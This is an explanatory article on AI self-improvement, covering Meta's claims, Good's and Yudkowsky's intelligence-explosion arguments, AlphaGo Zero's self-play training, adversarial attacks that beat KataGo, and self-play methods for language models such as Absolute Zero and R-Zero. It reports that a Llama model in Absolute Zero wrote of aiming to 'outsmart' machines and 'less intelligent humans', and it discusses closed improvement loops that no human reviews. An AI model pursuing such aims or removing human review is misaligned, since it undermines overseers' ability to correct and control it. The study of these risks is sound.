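# Autonomous self-improvement in frontier AI labs, and how it differs from AlphaGo-style self-play

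## What it means for an AI system to improve itself

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement means that a system helps produce a better version of itself or of its successor, as measured by some test or judge. The idea dates to the 1960s and has been speculative for most of the time since. In 2025 and 2026, the companies that build the largest AI models began to describe it as under way in their own labs. The term covers several different activities, including a game program learning from games against itself, a language model training on answers it wrote, an agent editing its own code, and a lab handing part of its research to AI.

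Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made one of these announcements in a letter of 30 July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that over the previous few months Meta had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and said that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across intellectual work, was "now in sight". He did not say which systems he meant, what they had improved, by how much, or what part Meta's engineers had played.

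Some of the press supplied that last missing detail themselves. Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* opened by reporting that researchers at Meta claimed to have seen the systems improve themselves "without human input", a phrase that does not appear in the letter. In Futurism's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Is Now Seeing Signs of Advanced AI Improving Itself*, Al-Sibai rightly complained that the claim lacked details, but also explained self-improving AI as AI that gets better "without human intervention". The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI* stayed closer to Zuckerberg's wording. The mistake is easy to make because "improving themselves" can mean that the systems were what got better or that they did the work alone, and a hurried reader will take it to mean both.

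The transcript of Zuckerberg's call with investors that day, Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), shows that he read the same sentences aloud near the start, although Al-Sibai also wrote that he left the glimpses out of the call. He came closer to giving evidence later, when an analyst from Goldman Sachs asked what Meta had learned about AI in recent months. Zuckerberg replied that teams inside the company were adapting Llama 4, Meta's language model at the time, "to build autonomous AI agents that can help improve the Facebook algorithm". He said this was happening "in low volume" and doubted that it had contributed much to the quarter's earnings. When another analyst asked about technical obstacles, he named self-improvement as an important area of research but declined to describe the work. He said Meta was pursuing it because a system meant to be smarter than people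 cannot learn only from people, so Meta would need to develop a way for it to improve itself, which suggests that Meta did not have one yet.

He explained what he meant by "glimpses" most fully in a later podcast interview, excerpted in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. He said a team at Facebook had turned a version of Llama 4 into an agent that submitted changes to parts of the Facebook algorithm, including some "that a mid-level engineer would get promoted for". The agent's changes made up a low percentage of all the improvements to Facebook and Instagram.

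This is real engineering, but it falls well short of what the sentence in the letter suggests. The agent ran on Llama 4 and improved the software that decides what Facebook's users see. Zuckerberg did not say that Llama 4 itself improved, or that the agent got better at its job. His claim about "our AI systems" holds only in the sense that one of Meta's AI systems improved another. People had built the agent, and Zuckerberg did not say who reviewed its changes before they reached users, how many changes it made, or how much effect they had. On the investor call he credited better recommendations with a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook that quarter, but he attributed no part of the rise to the agent.

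A year later, in an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg still described self-improving models as a future stage. *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026) summarizes his argument that once models can improve themselves, every competitive lab will have to devote substantial computing power to self-improvement or fall behind.

### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's seed AI

People care whether an agent edits Facebook's code because of an argument the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far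 behind.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that later writers have questioned Good's word "unquestionably". His argument shows that the machine could build a better machine, but not how much better, or whether the next step would be as easy as the last. If each gain makes possible a further gain half its size, the gains add up to twice the first and the process fades out, but if each makes possible another just as large, there is no such ceiling. Good assumed, without stating it, something like what the philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the proportionality thesis. It holds that, for systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

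Good's definition also sets a very high standard. A machine that beats every human at every intellectual task is far more capable than an agent that does the work of a mid-level engineer, and Good's argument doesn't cover anything in between. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) focuses mostly on that middle range. Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research organisation, used the name "seed AI" for a system "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Such a system starts out weak and contributes what little it can to its own development, which may later help it contribute more.

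Yudkowsky divided any process of improvement into an improver and the content it works on. Human culture has grown at an accelerating pace because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains acquiring it have stayed roughly constant. He called this kind of process *weakly* self-improving because the feedback stays within the content. In a *strongly* self-improving process, improvements to the content also make the improver more intelligent. Seed AI is meant to be strongly self-improving, and this is the origin of the most useful sense of "recursive", in which each gain raises the capacity to make further gains. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) still defines the term that way and traces it to Good and Yudkowsky.

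By this standard Facebook's agent was at most a weak case. The ranking software got better while the improver stayed the same.

Yudkowsky expected strong self-improvement to arrive in stages. At first, the AI makes small improvements to a handful of its own components, and the programmers do nearly everything that matters. Later, it may have taken over a significant share of the work, but overall progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. In the next stage, its improvements are the same kind as the programmers', though for a while the programmers are still better at making them. He also warned that one round of feedback need not lead to another. An AI that has improved one small part of itself may become slightly better, improve that part again, and then be unable to improve further.

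### What there is to change

A large language model such as Llama 4 is a calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, which determine nearly everything the model can do. A training program sets the weights automatically. It gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, and slightly adjusts each weight to make that word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The comparison provides the *training signal*, the information used to determine which of a learning system's outputs to make more likely. In this phase, people provide the signal unintentionally, through the text they have written.

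In *reinforcement learning*, the training signal is a score for each whole answer the model produces. The training program shifts the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. For example, a model might write sixteen versions of code that sorts a list, and the training program runs a set of tests on each. If three pass, training makes those three more likely and the other thirteen less likely. Someone has to supply the tests, even though no one needs to know how to write the code.

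An *evaluator* is whatever does the scoring, such as a test suite, the rules of a game, another model, or a person reading the answers. An evaluator whose verdict follows from fixed rules, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, is a *verifier*. Yudkowsky foresaw this dependence on evaluators in 2002. He thought an AI just clever enough to take part in its own creation would have to concentrate on small parts of itself, with clear measures of performance that the programmers supplied.

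A model's weights stop changing when training stops. A model that spends the day helping a programmer ends it with the same weights, unless someone trains it on that work. Everything around the model can still change. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To make an *agent*, engineers surround it with a *scaffold* made up of prompts, tools, a memory, and code that carries out the model's instructions on a computer, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. Improving the scaffold makes the agent better at its tasks without changing its weights.

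"The system improved" can refer to very different events. Zhang and colleagues sort self-improving systems by the layer that changes: the prompt, the store of memories and skills, the weights, or the scaffold code. An agent that writes itself a better note about how to use a search tool has changed its memory, while changing its weights requires a training run. A lab's AI may also work on the next model without changing any of its own layers, in which case the improvement is in its successor.

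### The loop and four questions to ask of it

In all these processes, something proposes a change, an evaluator scores the result, the change stays if the score is good enough, and the next round starts from there.

Many processes fit this outline. Natural selection does, with random mutations as the proposals; Yudkowsky described evolution as design-and-test with the intelligence set to zero. A script that tries random settings overnight and saves the best one also fits. We therefore learn very little from knowing that a lab runs such a loop. Four further questions capture most of the differences between loops.

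The effect of the loop depends on what it changes. At Facebook it changed ranking code, which matters to Facebook's users but has no obvious bearing on how good the next Llama is. A change to how a lab trains its models could carry over into every later model.

A system that improves itself needs a signal that shows whether its results are good. Zuckerberg said the aim at Facebook was quality and engagement, and Meta can measure engagement from what its users do. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself, the signal was who won, as determined by the rules of the game. A language model that grades its own essays has only its own assessment to rely on. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that models without outside feedback often fail to correct their reasoning errors, and sometimes do worse after revising.

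Self-improving systems differ in who approves a change. An engineer may reject code that passes its tests, or no one may review it at all. If the system proposes, checks and applies its own changes without human review, the loop is *closed*. People may still have chosen the goal and written the tests in a closed loop, so "autonomous" is a vague description unless the writer specifies which of these jobs people no longer do.

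The last question is whether the gain helps the next round of improvement. A better news feed does not make Llama 4 a better programmer. If an agent speeds up the training of the model it runs on, the new model may find speed-ups that the old one missed, or there may be none left worth finding. Good's intelligence explosion depends on the answer to this question, which is the hardest to answer from outside a lab.

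### Two meanings of "recursive"

Companies often mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". According to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September 2026 Associated Press story published by ABC News, some labs use the term whenever AI contributes to improving a model, while others reserve it for AI that does the improving fully autonomously.

Self-improvement in the wide sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed in that story to have achieved self-improvement in the narrow sense. Anthropic said its model Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision, and the "research intern" that OpenAI announced the same month works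 under human direction. Elon Musk described people as "gradually getting less and less in the loop" for his company xAI's Grok models.

Both usages depend on how much people are involved, while Yudkowsky's depends on whether gains lead to further gains. A process can meet one criterion without the other. An agent that tunes a program unsupervised all night but finds no improvements after the third hour is autonomous but hardly recursive. A lab whose models help its researchers build a better model sooner, which then speeds up their work further, has a recursive process even though people are involved at every step.

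There is still a reason to connect them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute and thinks fully autonomous self-improvement is a terrible idea, told the Associated Press that speed is what matters, because AI works much more quickly than people and the process gets faster as AI does more of it. That may well be right, but it depends on what the remaining people are doing. If they only sign off on results, removing them saves the time it takes to sign. If they supply most of the good ideas, they will still set the pace even when AI does a large share of the work, as in the middle period that Yudkowsky described.

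## How AlphaGo and its successors improved by playing themselves

Between 2015 and 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, built a series of programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. Once training had started, it needed almost no human involvement, which is why these programs are the usual comparison when a lab reports that its AI improves itself. People often call all of them AlphaGo, but they differed in their starting points and in how much help they had.

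### AlphaGo started from human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can follow every line of play to the end. A program has to narrow down the moves it examines and judge positions without playing the game out.

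In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network to propose moves and a value network to judge positions. The policy network first learned to predict human players' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, and matched the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of it then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely. Varying the opponents kept the copy from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version. After this training, the copy beat the original network in more than 80% of games. The value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions taken from self-play games.

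The finished AlphaGo relied only partly on self-play. Its candidate moves came from a network trained to imitate human players, while its estimate of who was winning came largely from self-play. The human-imitating network worked better for proposing moves during a match than the stronger network trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training settles on a single best one. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

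### One round of AlphaGo Zero's training

AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that starts with random weights. Given a position s, the network outputs a set of probabilities p, one for each possible move, and a value v. The value estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

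Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search* to explore possible continuations. Each search runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move that led there.

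For each move a from position s, the search keeps track of P(s, a), the probability the network gave it, N(s, a), the number of simulations that have tried it, and Q(s, a), its average value so far. At each step, a simulation takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = k · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum under the root counts the visits to all the moves from that position, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Q is high for moves that have turned out well, while U is high for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. A move's U shrinks as the search tries it more often.

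Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 10% and move B 60%, and after 100 simulations the search has tried A 10 times and B 60 times. With k set to 1, U is nearly equal for the two moves, at 0.09 for A and 0.10 for B. In general, if every move looks equally good, the visits end up roughly in the proportions the network proposed, and the search adds nothing to the network's proposal. But if the positions that follow A average +0.3 and those that follow B average 0, A's total is 0.39 and B's is 0.10, so the next simulations go to A.

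Say A gets 800 of the 1,600 simulations. The search converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a game, a move's probability in π is its share of the visits, so A, which the network gave a probability of 10%, now gets 50%. The program picks its move at random according to π, which gives it a variety of games to learn from. Later in the game, it always plays the most-visited move.

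The program plays both sides like this until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Each position then gets a label z, which is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If v was +0.2, the term is 0.64 if the player won and 1.44 if the player lost. The second term pulls p towards π. Move A contributes −0.5 × log 0.1 to it, or about 1.15, and would contribute only 0.35 if the network gave A 50%. The last term, in which c is a small constant, penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. Each adjustment moves the network's probability for A only slightly from 10% towards 50%, but in similar positions the network will also rate moves like A somewhat higher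 before any search begins.

Every 1,000 training steps, the latest version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best version then generated the next 25,000 training games.

### Why the loop climbs

In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program "becomes its own teacher". This works because the search plays better than the network that guides it, so the network can learn from the search. Without search, the network may misjudge a position in which it is about to lose a group of stones. When the search looks ten moves ahead, the stones are gone and the position is easy to judge.

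DeepMind measured the difference on the Elo scale, where a 200-point advantage means winning about 75% of games. The fully trained network rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. Training the network on π makes it better at predicting the search's results, so the next search starts from better predictions and finds stronger moves. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" for this reason.

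The improvement isn't guaranteed. According to the paper, the search "usually" selects much stronger moves, but it relies on v, and averaging won't remove a mistake that the network makes in every position along a line of play. The result z keeps v tied to the actual game because the rules determine it, independently of the network's estimates. It also gives the network something to learn from at the start, when the games are random and the values of v are meaningless, because each game still has a winner.

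The first run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After three hours, the program was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The speed of this progress set off a dispute that year about how suddenly more general AI might arrive.

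For comparison, DeepMind trained a network with the same architecture on human games alone. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

Besides self-play, the researchers' design choices clearly accounted for a lot of AlphaGo Zero's improvement. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same fixed set of games, so that only the design differed. Switching to a newer type of network from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero's total lead over the version that beat Lee Sedol was 1,446 points, but these figures come from separate tests, so one can't simply subtract the design gains from the total.

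### Chess, shogi and Atari

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, its Japanese relative. The program, AlphaZero, used the same loss, with z = 0 for a draw. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it didn't treat rotated and mirrored boards as equivalent, because the rules of chess aren't symmetrical in that way. It also dropped the 400-game test and always generated games with the latest weights.

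AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. During training, 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated games and 64 newer ones trained the network, so four hours amounted to more than two years of work for a single chip. In 100-game matches, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against Elmo, and won 60 and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

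The chess result is closer than it looks. The blog post *Truth from Zero* (2017) points out that a 64–36 score, with draws counting half, amounts to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. It also reports widespread criticism of the match conditions, which gave Stockfish a minute for each move, whether the move was critical or obvious.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game-playing program can be both general and strong. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random weights. The AlphaZero that beat Stockfish therefore couldn't play Go, and nothing it had learned about chess helped with shogi.

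AlphaZero still needed the rules to look ahead, because its search had to know what the board would look like after each move. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned to predict the effects of moves instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that MuZero's network converts the board, or the screen of a video game, into an internal summary, and the search runs on predictions of how that summary will change. MuZero also played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, and it set a new record on a collection of Atari video games. It could plan without a simulator, but it still needed results from the real game to learn from.

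### What people and the game supplied

Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo Zero's training algorithm ran "autonomously without human intervention". This is accurate about the run itself, since no one picked the games, labelled the positions or approved the new versions.

Before self-play began, researchers gave the program the rules of Go as a perfect simulator, which lists the legal moves, produces the position that follows each one and scores finished games. They decided what counted as winning. They designed the network for a 19-by-19 grid, wrote the search algorithm and set the hyperparameters, the numbers that govern training, such as how quickly to adjust the weights. An automatic procedure tuned the search settings, but the researchers chose that procedure and gave it a network from an earlier run. They also decided when to stop training, after about three days in one run and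 40 in the other.

Go is well suited to self-play because its rules are short, a computer can score a finished game almost instantly, and a terrible move does no harm. This let a program play 29 million games in 40 days. A robot learning to cook by trial and error would do a lot of physical damage before it succeeded.

Go is also a two-player *zero-sum* game, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Each game between two copies of the program ends in an unambiguous result, and the opponent is always about as strong as the program. An evenly matched opponent is important because a program that loses every game learns little about which of its moves were better.

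Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a new Go program against an existing strong one. A network with random weights would almost always lose to such an opponent, so they had to start it against early, weak versions and move on to stronger ones as it began to win. Self-play provides that progression automatically, since the opponent improves whenever the program does.

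Few other tasks have both an opponent and a final score, and writing an essay has neither. In mathematics, a proof checker can at least provide a strict test of success, as the rules do in Go. DeepMind's later system AlphaProof used one this way.

### Why AlphaGo Zero could not design a better AlphaGo

Self-play made AlphaGo Zero better at Go within each training run, but no better at designing learning programs. The program could only place a stone or pass, and training rewarded it only for winning. It could not edit its search code or choose a different network. DeepMind's researchers chose the larger network for the 40-day run, and they devised the changes that made AlphaZero more general and the idea behind MuZero.

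Feedback still occurred within a run, because the search that produced the network's training targets depended on the network itself. In Yudkowsky's terms, the network was part of both the content being improved and the improver. But the rest of AlphaGo Zero's improver, including the search rule, the loss and the network's design, stayed the same from the first game to the last.

There is also a limit to how well a program can play Go. The original AlphaGo paper, "Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search", notes that every position in a game of this kind has a definite outcome if both sides play perfectly. No program can do better than perfect play, and nobody knows how close today's programs are to it.

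A match in July 2026 gives a rough idea of their lead over people. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, an open-source program that trains in much the same way as AlphaZero, by two games to one. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap and had five hours in the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The report adds that KataGo had previously beaten professionals decisively at the same handicap. The program is clearly stronger than any person, but the best human player can overcome its lead with two extra stones and much more time to think.

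### The holes in KataGo's game

Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Since any weakness can lead to a loss, one might expect self-play in practice to find weaknesses and train them away. Wang and colleagues tested how close KataGo had come to an unexploitable strategy. They trained an adversary much as AlphaZero was trained, except that it played only against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, the adversary could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

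Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Under the scoring rules used in its training, KataGo lost the points for its own territory if even a few stray enemy stones remained there. This looks like a technicality, and a hard-coded rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

So the researchers trained another adversary with that rule in place. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then captured. It won 97% of games against the standard version of KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million simulations a move, KataGo lost 72% of the time. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often didn't fall until one move before it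 lost the ring.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer assistance. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

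KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. These results are evidence against the idea that self-play improves a program along a single scale of strength. A test like AlphaGo Zero's, in which each new version plays the previous best, can't detect a weakness that both versions share.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and one later version of KataGo beat it in all 50 games while running just 32 simulations a move. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations a move.

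Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more of this training had helped, and tried two other defences. A new version of the ring attack won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work from the research non-profit FAR.AI, puts the attack's win rate at 27% at 65,536 simulations, so extra search helped but didn't solve the problem. The researchers also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against the same network at 512 simulations.

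The second defence was an arms race. Over nine rounds, researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations. That adversary won only 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the defence had some effect. The last adversary from the arms race did better against deep search, winning 42% of games even at 65,536 simulations.

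The third defence addressed a possible cause. In a comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer had suggested that the network had learned a shortcut for judging whether a group of stones is safe, by passing counts of nearby empty points from stone to stone. The shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, and rings are too rare in ordinary games for training to correct it. The developer was over 70% confident that the main cause was this rarity combined with the use of a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods.

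Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program built on a transformer, a type of network that can connect distant points directly. It lost 78% of its games to a ring attack, even at 65,536 simulations. This is evidence against blaming convolutional networks, but not against blaming scarce data. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

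If that is right, the problem was which games KataGo trained on. The rules of Go scored every training game correctly, but those scores could only penalize mistakes that came up in play, and a copy of KataGo was unlikely to set the trap because it couldn't recognize it. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might work better than self-play, though this would take more computing power.

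## Language models that write their own training tasks and answers

The rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero both its positions and its results. Most of what people ask of a language model has no such rules, so to build something like self-play, researchers had to decide where the tasks would come from and what would mark the answers. Since 2022 they have had the model do more and more of the task writing and marking itself.

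### Tasks from people, answers from the model

In STaR (2022), one of the earliest of these methods, the model supplies only the reasoning. It works through problems that come with an answer key, and a program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer. *Fine-tuning*, which means further training on a chosen set of examples, then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in those attempts, and the cycle repeats. The key covers only final answers, so the program also keeps attempts that reach the right answer by luck after faulty reasoning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes STaR's method as still the basis of this kind of training.

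*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, also needs an answer key, but can learn from failures as well. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, define it by what people have to provide, which is a set of tasks with correct answers but no worked solutions. The model writes its own reasoning and an answer y, a checker compares y with the correct answer k, and training adjusts the weights θ to raise the average reward

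J(θ) = E[r(y, k)]

In the simplest case, r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

One widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares the attempts with one another. How hard training pushes towards or away from an attempt depends on its *advantage*:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

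If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that RLVR can work directly on a *base model*, one that has only learned to predict text. But people still had to collect the questions, often tens of thousands, and as a model improves, more of them become too easy for it to learn from.

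### Absolute Zero: puzzles marked by Python

Zhao and colleagues had the model write the questions too. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses one language model as both the *proposer* and the *solver* of small programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input, and the resulting output. The solver sees part of the puzzle and must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from some examples and a short description.

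In each round, the software shows the model a few puzzles from earlier rounds and asks for a different one. Suppose the model writes the input [5, 2, 9, 4] and a program that sorts a list and returns the third number. Python runs the program and gets 5. The software throws out programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs on two runs. If the puzzle passes, the solver tries it several times. Asked for an input that produces 5, it might answer [5, 5, 5]. Python would run the program on that list and get 5, so the software would accept the answer.

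Because Python computes the answer, the proposer can write puzzles that it couldn't reliably solve itself. It only has to choose a program and an input, while the solver may have to work backwards from the output.

The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if s > 0, and 0 if s = 0

If the solver attempts a puzzle eight times, the reward for the puzzle is 0.875 if it succeeds once, 0.5 if it succeeds four times, and zero if it always or never succeeds. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to puzzles that the solver can only just manage, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer. Both roles lose points for badly formatted responses, and training updates the same weights for both.

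The researchers started the system with a single puzzle, a program that returns its input unchanged. They trained several models this way, including two 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and tested them on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The average score of the version specialised for code rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all its puzzles were about code. Comparison models trained on coding tasks chosen by people gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

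Zhao and colleagues report that this result beat the best model trained on human-chosen tasks by 1.8 points. That model averaged 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics problems, but it started from the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5. The Absolute Zero Reasoner averaged only 46.8 when it started from the same version. Among models that started from the code version, the best one trained on human-chosen tasks averaged 44.3. Self-written puzzles were therefore competitive with human-chosen tasks, but which did better depended on the starting model.

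Larger models gained more. The code versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tests resembling the training puzzles, the smallest levelled off after about 200 training steps while the other two kept improving. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human-chosen problems.

Training the proposer mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers trained only the solver and relied on prompting for the proposer, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell further, to 43.8, when they stopped showing the proposer its old puzzles, which suggests that variety mattered more than precisely tuned difficulty.

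The Llama version also wrote some worrying text while reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues took this as a reason to keep overseeing such systems, even if people no longer have to write the tasks.

### R-Zero: an answer key by majority vote

Python can check answers to programming puzzles, but it can't check the answer to a mathematics problem written in ordinary English unless someone supplies the correct one. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the answer the model gives most often as correct. It makes two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them, and trains them in turn.

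The Solver answers each of the Challenger's problems ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If p is the share of answers that match the key, the Challenger earns

reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for writing many similar problems. Before the penalty, a problem on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1, one on which seven agree earns 0.6, and one on which all ten agree earns nothing. Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with a result from learning theory. The distance between the current Solver and an ideal one is at least p(1 − p)/2β², where β is a constant of the training method, and this minimum is largest when p is ½. The result treats p as the Solver's chance of being right, though here p measures only how often the Solver agrees with itself.

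After a few training steps, the Challenger's weights stay fixed while it writes 8,000 problems. The software keeps the problems on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver then trains on them with GRPO, earning a reward of 1 whenever it matches the majority answer, and the next round begins.

The Solver can learn from its own votes because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single answer. On 200 problems from the first round, the untrained model agreed with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o 48% of the time, while the majority vote agreed with them 79% of the time. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learned from a search that played better than the network alone.

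R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to between 49 and 50 (the paper's figures differ). The model's average on three general reasoning tests rose from 26.3 to 31.2 according to the results table, although the abstract gives a larger gain. Its score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one of the two hardest mathematics tests for this model, fell from 10.3 to 9.6.

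The improvement soon stopped. The 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose by 5.5 points in the first round and by only one more point over the next two, then fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round.

The answer key also became less accurate as the problems got harder. By the third round, the majority vote agreed with GPT-4o 63% of the time. A separate check using Google's Gemini found 49% agreement for that round, yet the 4-billion-parameter model was then at its peak. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71% of its key was still correct, so wrong answers can't fully explain the decline. Huang and colleagues suspect that model collapse, in which a model gets worse from training on its own output, also contributed.

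They also tried using one set of weights for both roles, as in Absolute Zero. Performance then peaked after the first round, and the answer key was less accurate throughout. Absolute Zero avoids part of this problem because Python's answer doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

People still chose R-Zero's subject and level. They instructed the Challenger to write competition mathematics problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Problems with human-provided answers also remained useful. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on them as well as with R-Zero gave a score 2.35 points higher than training on them alone.

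### What researchers changed in 2026

R-Zero can reward a broken problem as if it were a hard one. If a problem leaves out a number needed to solve it, the Solver's answers may disagree, which earns the Challenger a high reward. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) measured how many of R-Zero's problems were valid before and after the filter, repaired faulty ones, and compared Solvers trained on the original and repaired versions.

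Other work changed how the Challenger chooses its problems. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), several variants of the Solver answer each problem, and the Challenger earns extra reward when they disagree. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's basic reward but uses a diagnosis of the Solver to decide what it should practise. Both still take their answers from the Solvers' votes, so choosing better problems doesn't by itself make the answer key more reliable.

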